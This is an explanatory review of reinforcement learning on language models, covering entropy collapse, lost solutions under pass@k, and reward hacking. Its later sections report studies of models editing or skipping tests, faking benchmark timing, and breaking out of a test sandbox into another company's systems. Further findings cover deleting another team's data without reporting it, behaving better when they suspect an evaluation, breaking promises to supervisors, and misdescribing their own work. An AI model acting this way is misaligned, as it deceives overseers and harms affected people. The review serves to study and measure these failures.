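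Jin and colleagues also trained on smaller sets of problems, some chosen at random and some taken from a few clusters of similar problems. Entropy fell further as the sets shrank. It also tended to fall further for the clustered sets, which the researchers attribute to their lack of diversity, but the differences between clustered and random sets were small (0.024 against 0.029 for 616 problems), and one of the five comparisons went the other way. Set size had a larger effect. A model is probably trained on each problem many more times when the set is small, so repetition could explain as much of the fall as lack of variety.

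The two runs that used advantages of only one sign differed the most. Entropy fell to 0.015, the lowest of any run, with only positive advantages and rose to 0.884 with only negative ones. Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of collapse.

Jin and colleagues' explanation is that a model samples likely tokens most often, so rewards mostly make likely tokens likelier. Frequency alone cannot be the reason, as with the similar argument by Zhang, Fu and colleagues, so the experiment is better evidence than the argument. Surprisingly, the run without positive advantages still achieved most of the usual gain in accuracy, from 20.4 to 42.7 per cent, purely by making bad answers less likely.

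### Agents that fall into an echo trap

An agent acts over several turns, and its early moves determine what it sees later, whereas a model solving a mathematics problem gives one answer and stops. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models on four tasks: a bandit problem; Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them; Frozen Lake, in which the agent crosses a slippery grid; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The models had 0.5 billion parameters, except in WebShop, where the model had 3 billion.

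On the bandit problem and Sokoban, performance improved at first and later collapsed. The agent in the shop started out fairly competent and kept improving. Early in training, the bandit agents reasoned in varied ways about what the options' names meant and what reward each might give. Later they repeated the same wording. The researchers call this an echo trap. When a line of reasoning happens to come before a reward, training makes the agent produce it more often, and the agent then trains on that output.

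The researchers looked for signs that appear before a drop in performance. One is the spread (standard deviation) of rewards among attempts at the same task. Another is the size of the gradient, which determines how strongly an update changes the model. The table gives the training steps at which these signs appeared. The reward figures come from PPO runs.

| Task | Spread of rewards | Average reward | Gradient spikes |
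|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Drops sharply at 40 | Collapses at 90 | 90 |
| Bandit | Lowest at about 70 | Peaks at 120 | 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near 10 | Collapses near 10 | 110 |

The warning came 50 steps ahead on Frozen Lake, but there was none on Sokoban. Once the gradient spiked, recovery was unlikely. The spread of rewards is also ambiguous, because it reaches zero both when every attempt fails and when every attempt succeeds. On Frozen Lake it fell while the agent was performing almost as well as it could, so the drop looked the same as it would have if the agent had mastered the task.

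Entropy was also hard to interpret. It declined steadily in the healthiest runs, although someone who had read only about mathematics training would have taken that decline as a warning sign. When GRPO runs collapsed on the bandit problem and Sokoban, entropy rose rapidly or moved erratically.

### When reasoning no longer depends on the problem

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, explain how an agent can become repetitive while its entropy stays high. They call the problem template collapse. Let X be the input, meaning everything the agent has in front of it, and Z the reasoning it writes. The total variety in its reasoning then splits into two parts:

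H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z|X)

Ordinary entropy metrics track H(Z|X), the variety in the agent's reasoning about one input. The mutual information, I(X; Z), is how much the reasoning reveals about which input the agent was given.

Suppose an agent faces two puzzles equally often and has four equally likely lines of reasoning for each. If the two sets of four don't overlap, H(Z) is 3 bits, H(Z|X) is 2 bits and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the agent instead uses the same four for both puzzles, its reasoning no longer depends on the puzzle and the mutual information is zero, but its entropy on each puzzle, H(Z|X), is still 2 bits.

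To estimate mutual information during training, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each piece of reasoning given each input in the batch. They then check whether that probability is highest for the input that produced the reasoning. With 64 inputs, reasoning that ignores the input would pass this check 1.56 per cent of the time.

The researchers trained models on seven tasks, including Sokoban, Frozen Lake and WebShop, mostly with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the runs they tracked closely, mutual information fell well before performance did, while the entropy of the reasoning stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best estimate of mutual information had a correlation of +0.39 with success, while the correlations for the entropy measures ranged from −0.11 to −0.14. Mutual information is the better predictor, but a correlation of 0.39 leaves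 most of the differences between runs unexplained. The agents' reasoning also became shorter, which the researchers take as a further sign of templates, though it might equally be a sign of skill.

*RAGEN-2* traces the problem to inputs on which all attempts earn nearly the same reward. The advantages on these inputs are close to zero, so the reward hardly affects the update, which the KL penalty and entropy bonus dominate. *RAGEN-2* tests this by sorting the inputs into four groups by how much the rewards varied and training a separate model on each group. Both success and mutual information declined from the group with the most variation to the group with the least.

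The entropy bonus seems more likely than the KL penalty to make the agent's reasoning less dependent on the input. It rewards spreading out the probabilities whatever the input, and if it were the only training objective, the agent would write random text unrelated to the puzzle. The KL penalty keeps the model closer to the original model's reasoning about each input, which should preserve some dependence on it. A developer who responds to falling entropy with a larger bonus could therefore raise the measured entropy while making the reasoning worse.

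### Training on human preferences

Chat assistants are usually also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and its score becomes the reward. A checking program gives two correct proofs the same reward, but a reward model's scores rarely tie, so two equally good poems might score 0.7 and 0.9. With a KL penalty weight β of 0.05, the best policy multiplies the odds in favour of the second poem by e⁴, or about 55.

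In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk and colleagues (2024) compared models after RLHF with models trained only to imitate example answers. The RLHF models coped better with unfamiliar inputs, but their answers to any one input were much less varied. On some measures, their answers to different inputs were also more alike, which resembles template collapse.

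Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, also looked for similarity between different models. They gave many language models open-ended requests with many good answers. Individual models repeated themselves, and models from different developers often produced strikingly similar answers. Reward models also matched people's ratings less well where people's tastes differed. This suggests one way preference training could make answers more alike. A reward model that has learned the average taste gives a low score to an answer that some people would love and others dislike. But the models were finished products that had also learned from much of the same text, so comparing them cannot show how much of the similarity came from RLHF.

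Measuring each model's entropy would not have revealed the similarity between them, because two models could each choose evenly among the same five story ideas.

### Varied words and varied ideas

Token entropy mostly tracks variety in wording. In the experiments of Jin and colleagues, its correlation with the variety of word sequences in the answers was 0.88. Their plain run with four updates ended at 0.018 nats per token. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, even this low entropy adds up to about 18 nats, equivalent to an even choice among some 59 million answers. Nearly all of them could be the same solution with small changes in phrasing.

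Average entropy can also fall almost to zero while a model still uses different strategies. Suppose a model knows two quite different proofs of a theorem, chooses between them with equal probability at the first token, and then always writes the chosen proof in the same words. If each proof is 500 tokens long, the average entropy is 1/500, or 0.002 bits per token. A monitor that tracks this average would show complete collapse, even though the model still uses both proofs.

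Some researchers therefore measure semantic entropy. They sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy over the groups. The model with two proofs would score 1 bit, and a model that rephrased a single proof in many ways would score zero. The result depends on what counts as the same meaning. Two proofs that differ only in one clever step might fall into one group or two, and that step may be the kind of alternative that training has made rare.

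## Does a model lose solutions it could once find?

Entropy can fall because a model has learned to avoid wrong answers or because it has lost rare right ones. To tell these cases apart, researchers let the model attempt each problem many times and check whether any attempt succeeds.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

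pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A benchmark score is the average over its problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a base model (the model before reward training) solves one problem with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.02. Its average pass@1 over the two problems is 0.16. Given 256 attempts, it almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is 0.997. Training then raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 rises to 0.45, but pass@256 falls to 0.5 because no number of attempts will solve the second problem. The base model has the higher pass rate from seven attempts onwards.

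Researchers don't know p, so they sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With ten answers, two of them correct, there are 252 ways to choose five, and 56 of these contain no correct answer. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Putting p = 0.2 into the first formula gives 0.67, but this shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average.

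A softmax policy gives every possible answer some probability, so whether a solution counts as lost depends on the number of attempts. A solution with a 1 in 10,000 chance on each attempt has a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts and a 56 per cent chance in 8,192.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion on six benchmarks, from school word problems to the AIME competition. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures.

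The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, four were solved only by the base model and one only by the trained model.

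The loss of solutions grew as training went on. The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO performed on competition problems held out from training.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they write that base models "consistently" overtake trained ones. When they compared six training algorithms on this model, the versions trained with three of them scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts on the same problems, and all six versions did so on the easier MATH500.

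An exact gradient would eventually make every rewarded solution more likely, so the loss probably comes from limited sampling. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) argues that models mainly lose solutions to problems the base model rarely solves. GRPO learns nothing from such a problem until one of the sampled answers is correct, and updates on other problems can make the rare solution rarer before that happens. Zhou's experiments are weak support, because the paper counts more lost problems among those rarely solved than in total. The argument does explain why the number of answers sampled during training matters. When Yue and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question instead of 8, pass@128 improved, although the base model still scored higher.

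### What longer training adds

Many of the runs that Yue and colleagues studied were short and covered one kind of task. ProRL (2025) describes a training recipe from Nvidia that runs for much longer on a mixture of tasks and takes several steps to keep the model exploring. It reports that the recipe expands the range of problems a model can solve.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with ProRL, tracked which questions a model gained or lost the ability to solve. It gave ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter models and their starting model at least 1,024 attempts at each question, and often several thousand. Of the 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL and the starting model both solved 2,388, and neither solved 793. ProRL solved 48 that the starting model did not, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model did.

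Some of these changes are due to chance, since even an unchanged model would solve slightly different questions if sampled twice. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so 175 losses against 48 gains is good evidence of a net loss. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model lost 23 questions and gained 16 after its reward training, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The best evidence that ProRL adds solutions is that its first version stayed ahead of the starting model on three types of puzzle, including colouring graphs of 20 points, at the largest number of attempts tested. On other puzzles the starting model caught up or overtook it. On a leg-counting task, ProRL was right 28 per cent of the time on the first attempt, against 4 per cent for the starting model. But after 1,024 attempts, the starting model had solved 40 per cent of the questions and ProRL 30 per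 cent.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how many attempts the user can make. On a hard set of graph-colouring problems, ProRL solved 96 per cent on the first attempt and the starting model solved 12 per cent, though both reached 100 per cent within 2,048 attempts. ProRL is the better choice for anyone who needs an answer in one attempt. The starting model's broader coverage is useful only to someone who can run hundreds of attempts and recognise the correct one.

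Training for longer does not by itself add solutions. Wu and colleagues also tracked a model during 300 steps of training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On a benchmark of olympiad problems, the model had gained solutions to 13 questions and lost solutions to 22 by step 30. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61. ProRL differs from such runs in several ways, so its gains cannot be attributed to longer training.

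### Lucky guesses and remembered answers

Pass@k can overstate a base model's ability because it usually checks only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64 per cent chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues took several precautions against lucky guesses. They included programming tasks, where a guess is unlikely to pass every test. They removed the AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and the curves still crossed on the remaining 18 of 30. They also read the successful answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve. On a school-level benchmark, the base model had solved 25 of these problems and reasoned soundly at least once on 24. On AIME, it had reasoned soundly on five of the six that the researchers could judge. These checks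 make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole effect, but they cover few problems.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an answer as correct only if another language model judged its reasoning sound. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

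Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90 per cent of the time and unsound reasoning 30 per cent, and one attempt in five is sound. The average reward is then 0.42. Sound attempts earn 0.48 more than the average and unsound ones 0.12 less, so training favours the sound ones. The calculation is right, but it treats all sound reasoning alike. A model could reason soundly more often and still lose a rare method that is the only one that works on some problem. Their result therefore weakens the claim that base models reason more broadly than trained ones, but it doesn't show that every good solution survives training.

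The base model's original training text may also have included a benchmark's problems and answers, and the model could recall a partly memorized answer over many attempts. Problems published after a model's release avoid this. AIME 2025 took place after the release of two models that Wu and colleagues trained with DAPO. One gained two questions on it and lost none, while the other gained two and lost three. These numbers are too small to show how much memorization contributes.

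### Solutions from a teacher

Training on worked solutions can extend the range of problems a model can solve more reliably than reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems, once with DAPO and once by imitating written solutions. Imitation maintained or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (41 per cent to 36), but imitation scored higher with 256 attempts (67 per cent to 55).

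Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined the two approaches. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find the limit of what it could solve, and chose 20 problems near that limit. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to these problems, then with GRPO, and repeated the process twice. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

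This shows that reward training doesn't have to reduce coverage. But the teacher supplied solutions to problems on which the model would otherwise have earned no reward, so it doesn't show that a model can discover new methods through reward alone.

### Random changes to the weights

GRPO raises the probability of the particular answers that earned a reward. Evolution strategies search in a different way. They make many copies of a model, add small random changes to the weights of each, and measure how much reward each copy earns. The model then moves towards the changes that did well:

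θ_new = θ + (α/N) Σ zᵢεᵢ

Here θ is the model's weights, α is the step size, N is the number of copies, εᵢ is the random change to copy i, and zᵢ is that copy's reward relative to the others.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared evolution strategies with GRPO using equal amounts of computation. They trained three models on school mathematics and tested them on six benchmarks. They trained a fourth model on harder mathematics and tested it on four benchmarks. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32, in per cent.

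| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5 billion | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

Evolution strategies always gave a higher pass@32 than GRPO but a lower pass@1. Part of the difference may be that the models learned less from evolution strategies and so lost less. That would explain the result for the larger Qwen model, which hardly changed, but not for the Llama model, which gained 1.8 points on both measures.

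Ba and colleagues offer variety among the copies as an explanation. If one copy solves a problem with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and each makes one attempt, at least one succeeds 91 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for two attempts by a single model with a probability of 0.5. But training ends with one model, and their proof that it keeps this advantage requires conditions that may not hold in practice.

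*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters. On school mathematics, evolution strategies usually matched reinforcement learning at two attempts and beat it with more, and the base model never overtook evolution strategies. For the largest models, Hayes and colleagues used reward-trained versions published by other groups, so differences in training recipes may account for some of the gap.

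### Same entropy, different losses

A model's average entropy is not enough to identify any of these losses. Suppose a model is right half the time, with four equally likely correct answers (two methods, each in two wordings) and 16 equally likely wrong ones. Its entropy over whole answers is 4 bits. If training removes only the wrong answers, entropy falls to 2 bits and accuracy rises to 100%. If training instead leaves one method in four equally likely wordings, entropy and accuracy are the same, but the model has lost a method.

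*Not All Entropy Is Equal* separates these parts. It compares six training algorithms on Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and ranking the algorithms by entropy gives a different order than ranking them by accuracy. Much of the measured entropy comes from wrong answers. On the same questions, wrong answers had higher entropy than right ones in all 12 trained models, clearly so in ten. A method that preserves entropy may therefore mostly preserve wrong answers.

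The researchers also grouped correct answers by solution method and calculated the effective number of methods, which gives little weight to rare ones. Every trained model they could assess had fewer than its base model, keeping between 84 and 99.9 per cent. Models trained with the algorithm that drove entropy close to zero kept the fewest at both sizes. With that algorithm, the smaller model's pass@64 on MATH500 fell from 92.8 to 85.6 per cent, even though its accuracy with one attempt rose. Models that kept more methods tended to have higher pass@64, but the comparison involves only 11 models from one family, each trained once.

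Losses look much larger on problems that can be solved in many ways. *EliteReplay* (2026), which tested models on writing database queries, reports that ordinary training kept only 30 to 39 per cent of the base model's correct strategies. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model could solve 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards. Pass@k doesn't measure this loss, because it counts a problem as solved whether the model can find one correct method or five. Losing a spare method does no harm on that problem, but it may matter on a later one where the usual method fails.

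### Getting lost solutions back

Raising the sampling temperature makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. Yue and colleagues raised it until a trained model's entropy matched the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A higher temperature spreads probability over all unlikely tokens, most of which do not lead to a solution.

More training on the same reward is unlikely to recover a solution the model no longer produces, because there is nothing to reward. Zhou points out that a KL penalty has a similar weakness when training estimates it from the current model's answers, which no longer include the lost solution. Such a penalty has to start before the model loses the solution.

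Changing the training method is more promising. Ba and colleagues trained some models with GRPO for half the updates and then evolution strategies for the rest. The Llama model reached a pass@32 of 78.5 per cent, compared with 77.0 with GRPO throughout and 78.6 before training. The second stage may have recovered lost solutions, or the model may have lost fewer because it had only half as much GRPO. Testing the model on the same questions before and after the second stage would show whether it recovered any.

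Replaying earlier correct solutions during training also helps. *EliteReplay* used replay to prevent loss and kept about 60 per cent of the base model's strategies. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* reports that replay reverses the collapse, but more variety at the end of training could mean either that solutions returned or that they never disappeared.

A developer who has kept the base model can avoid this loss by using both models. In the example with two problems, 128 attempts from each model will almost certainly solve the first problem and have a 92 per cent chance of solving the second. The combined score is 0.96, close to the base model's 0.997, and the trained model still provides the reliable first answer.

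### What a new proof shows about exploration

OpenAI recently disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry by finding an arrangement of points that no mathematician had discovered. Hayes and colleagues note that this required many candidate proofs, so one correct attempt was enough. They also attribute much of the recent progress in such reasoning to reward training. If that is right, reward training does not prevent a model from reaching a new result.

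The proof does not show whether training made the decisive idea more or less likely. To find out, one would have to give the base model the same number of attempts, the same tools and the same method of selecting proofs. A single success is also weak evidence about which other ideas the model can no longer find. The pass@k studies measure such losses directly, but only on problems with known answers and in models with at most 32 billion parameters.

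## Do language models pursue reward proxies at the expense of the task?

The pass@k studies used problems with known answers, so a program could check a model's answers directly. For many other tasks, developers have to reward a proxy, a sign that usually accompanies success, such as software passing its tests or a grading model approving an answer. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task.

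### From a lucky skip to a habit

Suppose a developer trains a model to repair faulty programs. After each attempt, a checking program runs the software's tests and gives a reward of 1 if none fails. Programmers can mark a test to be skipped, and a skipped test cannot fail. In seven of its eight attempts at one hard bug, the model tries to repair the code but doesn't succeed. In the eighth, it happens to mark the failing test as skipped, as programmers in its original training text sometimes do.

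The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so GRPO gives the eighth attempt an advantage of +2.65 and the seven attempts at repair −0.38 each. The update makes skipping more likely and those repairs less likely. Skipping also works on later bugs, while a particular repair rarely fixes more than one.

The earlier formula for a softmax policy with two actions gives a rough estimate of how quickly a model learns to skip. Suppose that on hard bugs honest work passes the tests 10 per cent of the time and skipping always passes, so the reward gap is 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, the chance of skipping rises from 1 to 50 per cent in about 600 steps and reaches 99 per cent after another 600. On easy bugs, where honest work passes 95 per cent of the time, the gap is only 0.05, and the rise to 50 per cent takes about 10,800 steps. The habit should therefore form on tasks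 that the model usually fails. A network that uses the same weights for every task may then carry it over to easy ones.

If the developer later corrects the checking program so that a skipped test counts as a failure, skipping earns a reward of 0 and honest work earns 0.1. The chance of skipping then takes about 5,400 steps to fall from 99 to 50 per cent, nine times as long as it took to rise, because honest work still earns so little. Deducting a point for every skip shortens the fall to about 490 steps. These figures illustrate the asymmetry but don't predict how long retraining would take, because a real language model has no separate score for skipping.

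### How often models hack

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noticed impossibly high scores on its tests of software development and AI research. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3's program instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed. It also interfered with the timing so that it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

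o3 hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, one of METR's collections of tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30 per cent. On one of those tasks, o3 hacked in every run. METR suggests that seeing the whole scoring function made the difference, but the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who hacked in a similar way. They did have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

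METR had to review suspicious runs by hand. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided most of this work by altering the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that they contradicted the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the written instructions and leave the tests alone, so any program that passed had to be a hack.

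When programming tasks were altered so that they could not be passed honestly, GPT-5 hacked 76 per cent of one set of bug-repair tasks, but only 2.9 per cent of a similar set of short puzzles. In another set of bug-repair tasks, where two tests contradicted each other, it hacked 54 per cent. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including code that recognised a particular test and gave the answer it expected. Letting models try again after a failure raised the average hacking rate from 33 to 38 per cent, which is consistent with the idea that models turn to hacking when honest work fails. These rates are little evidence of how often the same models hack tasks they could pass honestly.

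### Scores in late 2026

Hacking continued in 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated. That month, a group of OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

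OpenAI later built an evaluation based on this incident to test whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

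In December the AI security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest hacking rate, at 0.8 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large suggest that training on reward need not produce hacking, although they could also reflect how well each model recognises a test.

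Fable 5.2 seems to cheat less when it is told that its behaviour is being measured. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment that placed models in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when a line at the start of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

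On a wider set of such environments, peralice measured a hacking rate of about 10 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 30 per cent for Opus 5.5, two models that Gray Swan had scored equally. Some of Fable 5.2's hacks were hard to spot. The numbers in its descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and peralice at first thought that the grader had made a mistake.

Anthropic's own measurements also show that awareness of testing affects what its models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2's sister model, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse. If it made the model behave better, the audits underestimate how often the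 model misbehaves when it does not suspect a test.

### A fixation on goblins

A model can also fixate on something trivial that happened to accompany reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 per cent because of the reward for the "nerdy" personality mentioned earlier. OpenAI found that this personality produced 2.5 per cent of all answers but 66.7 per cent of the uses of the word. On average, its answers therefore used "goblin" about 78 times as often as other answers did.

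Only answers written under the instructions for the nerdy personality earned the reward, but mentions of goblins increased during training at nearly the same relative rate with and without those instructions. Developers also reused some of the model's answers as examples for later models to imitate. GPT-5.5's training examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too.

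OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training examples. GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, but its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. The model was still receiving examples to imitate, so the habit's persistence is not evidence of compulsion. The mentions also displaced little of value.

### From hacking to other misbehaviour

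A willingness to cheat might spread beyond the setting that rewarded it, as a taste for goblins can. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that reward hacking learned in production-like training led to other misbehaviour. According to InternetUA, a further Anthropic study in August 2026 found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

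An experiment by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research suggests one way hacking may lead to dishonesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied snapshots of o3 from a training run aimed at improving its abilities, before any safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. The researchers gave one copy of each snapshot the belief that graders reward finishing by any means, and another copy the belief that they reward admitting failure.

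Training made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed would earn reward. That belief had little effect on the early snapshot's honesty but a large effect on the late one's. The same happened in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Such a model might behave well under a good grader and badly under a poor one, so a single measure of its honesty would be misleading.

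### What are the models after?

A model that hacks might be pursuing reward itself, a high score, or a finished task. It might also have no such goal and be repeating what worked in training. All of these can produce the same hack, so counting hacks cannot show which explanation is correct.

Some models reason explicitly about graders. Højmark and colleagues asked a late snapshot from a training run for a random odd number and included a stray block of data indicating that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. OpenAI calls such reasoning metagaming. It is suggestive evidence that models pursue reward proxies, but models can also act on beliefs about a grader without mentioning them, and their written reasoning does not always match their actions.

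Højmark and colleagues therefore developed a test that does not rely on the model's reasoning. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. In one copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python), while another authority, such as the developer, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The researchers then measured

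grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the other authority prefers them

If the first copy used comprehensions in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap would be +40 points. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap. One that used comprehensions purely from habit would have a gap of zero, because both copies would use them equally often.

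Over o3's training, the grader gap tended to grow, while the gaps between other authorities stayed close to zero. The snapshots tested lacked the safety training that the released o3 received. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that other researchers had trained to hack. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This is good evidence that training on reward can make a model more responsive to what it believes graders want. It does not show that the model values reward for its own sake, because a model might also please graders to avoid being modified.

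The goal of completing the task explains some hacks well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for answers they needed for their test, and Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 often hacked when the only alternative was to fail. But whether the late snapshot broke its promise about the restricted tool depended heavily on which outcome it believed graders rewarded. A model that aimed only to finish the task would have broken the promise under either belief.

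Other evidence suggests that models hack out of habit. The grader gap changed much less in a second model trained to hack, based on Kimi K2.5, than in the first. Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can hack by following a narrow learned rule, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering reward. In many of METR's runs on one programming task, o3 wrote code to read test answers that were not there. This looks like a habit carried over from training, where answers may sometimes have been available, but o3 could also have been trying to get a high score and wrongly guessed that the answers were there.

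METR's evaluations gave o3 no reward and did not change its weights, so they show what past reward had taught it, much as the coin experiment showed what CoinRun agents had learned. Behaviour on tasks with no sign of a grader would be more informative, but a programming task with tests always contains something resembling one. When METR presented a task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 attempts. METR thinks the model could probably detect that the story was contrived.

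These explanations could all be true of the same model. Reward might have strengthened a habit of skipping tests, a preference for finished tasks and an expectation of what graders like. The growing grader gap suggests that the expectation about graders became more important during o3's training, but it does not show that every hack comes from it.

### Does hacking stop when a model is told not to?

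A model can act on a prohibition in its prompt without further training, but a compulsive model should tend to ignore it. The results below come from Zhong and colleagues; *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview; and *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks.

| Model and task | Hacking rate, ordinary or loose prompt | With a prompt against hacking |
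|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, puzzles with contradictory tests | 92% | 1% |
| o3, puzzles with contradictory tests | over 85% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible programming tasks | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, impossible computer-use tasks | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible programming tasks | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible computer-use tasks | 13.3% | 3.8% |
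| 22 models, cybersecurity tasks | 33.0% | 8.5% |

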